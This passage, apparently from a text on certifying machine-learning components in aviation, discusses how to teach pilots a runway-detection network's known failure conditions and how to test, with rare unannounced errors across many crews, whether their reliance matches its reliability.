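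Lyons and colleagues recommend letting users experience a system in action. For a learned component, that should include its known mistakes. Pilots learning to use the runway network could fly an approach to a wet runway in low sun, watch the network's position estimate drift, and find out which other instrument reveals the error. Instructors should teach such limits as conditions a pilot can recognise from the cockpit, such as "less reliable at night", rather than as an average accuracy of 99%, which a crew can't use.

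Testers should then check whether crews' reliance on the network changes with its reliability. They could have crews fly many ordinary approaches, some by day and some at night, and insert a few errors without warning. They would then compare how often crews check the position and how many errors they catch in daylight and in darkness. The errors have to be rare, because a crew that sees an error in one of every ten simulator approaches will be far more watchful than a pilot who rarely sees one. If the network goes wrong once in 1,000 landings, a pilot who makes 300 landings a year will meet an error about every three years.

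Each crew can be fully surprised only once, so the number of crews also limits what the test can show. As with 30 faultless missions, 30 crews who each catch one unexpected error would show only that at least about 90% of such crews would catch it. A safety assessment that assumes pilots will catch nearly every error needs stronger evidence.

Crews' trust should be checked again after the network is retrained, because pilots developed it using the old version, which may have failed in different conditions. Testers should tell crews which conditions have changed and repeat the unannounced errors in those conditions.
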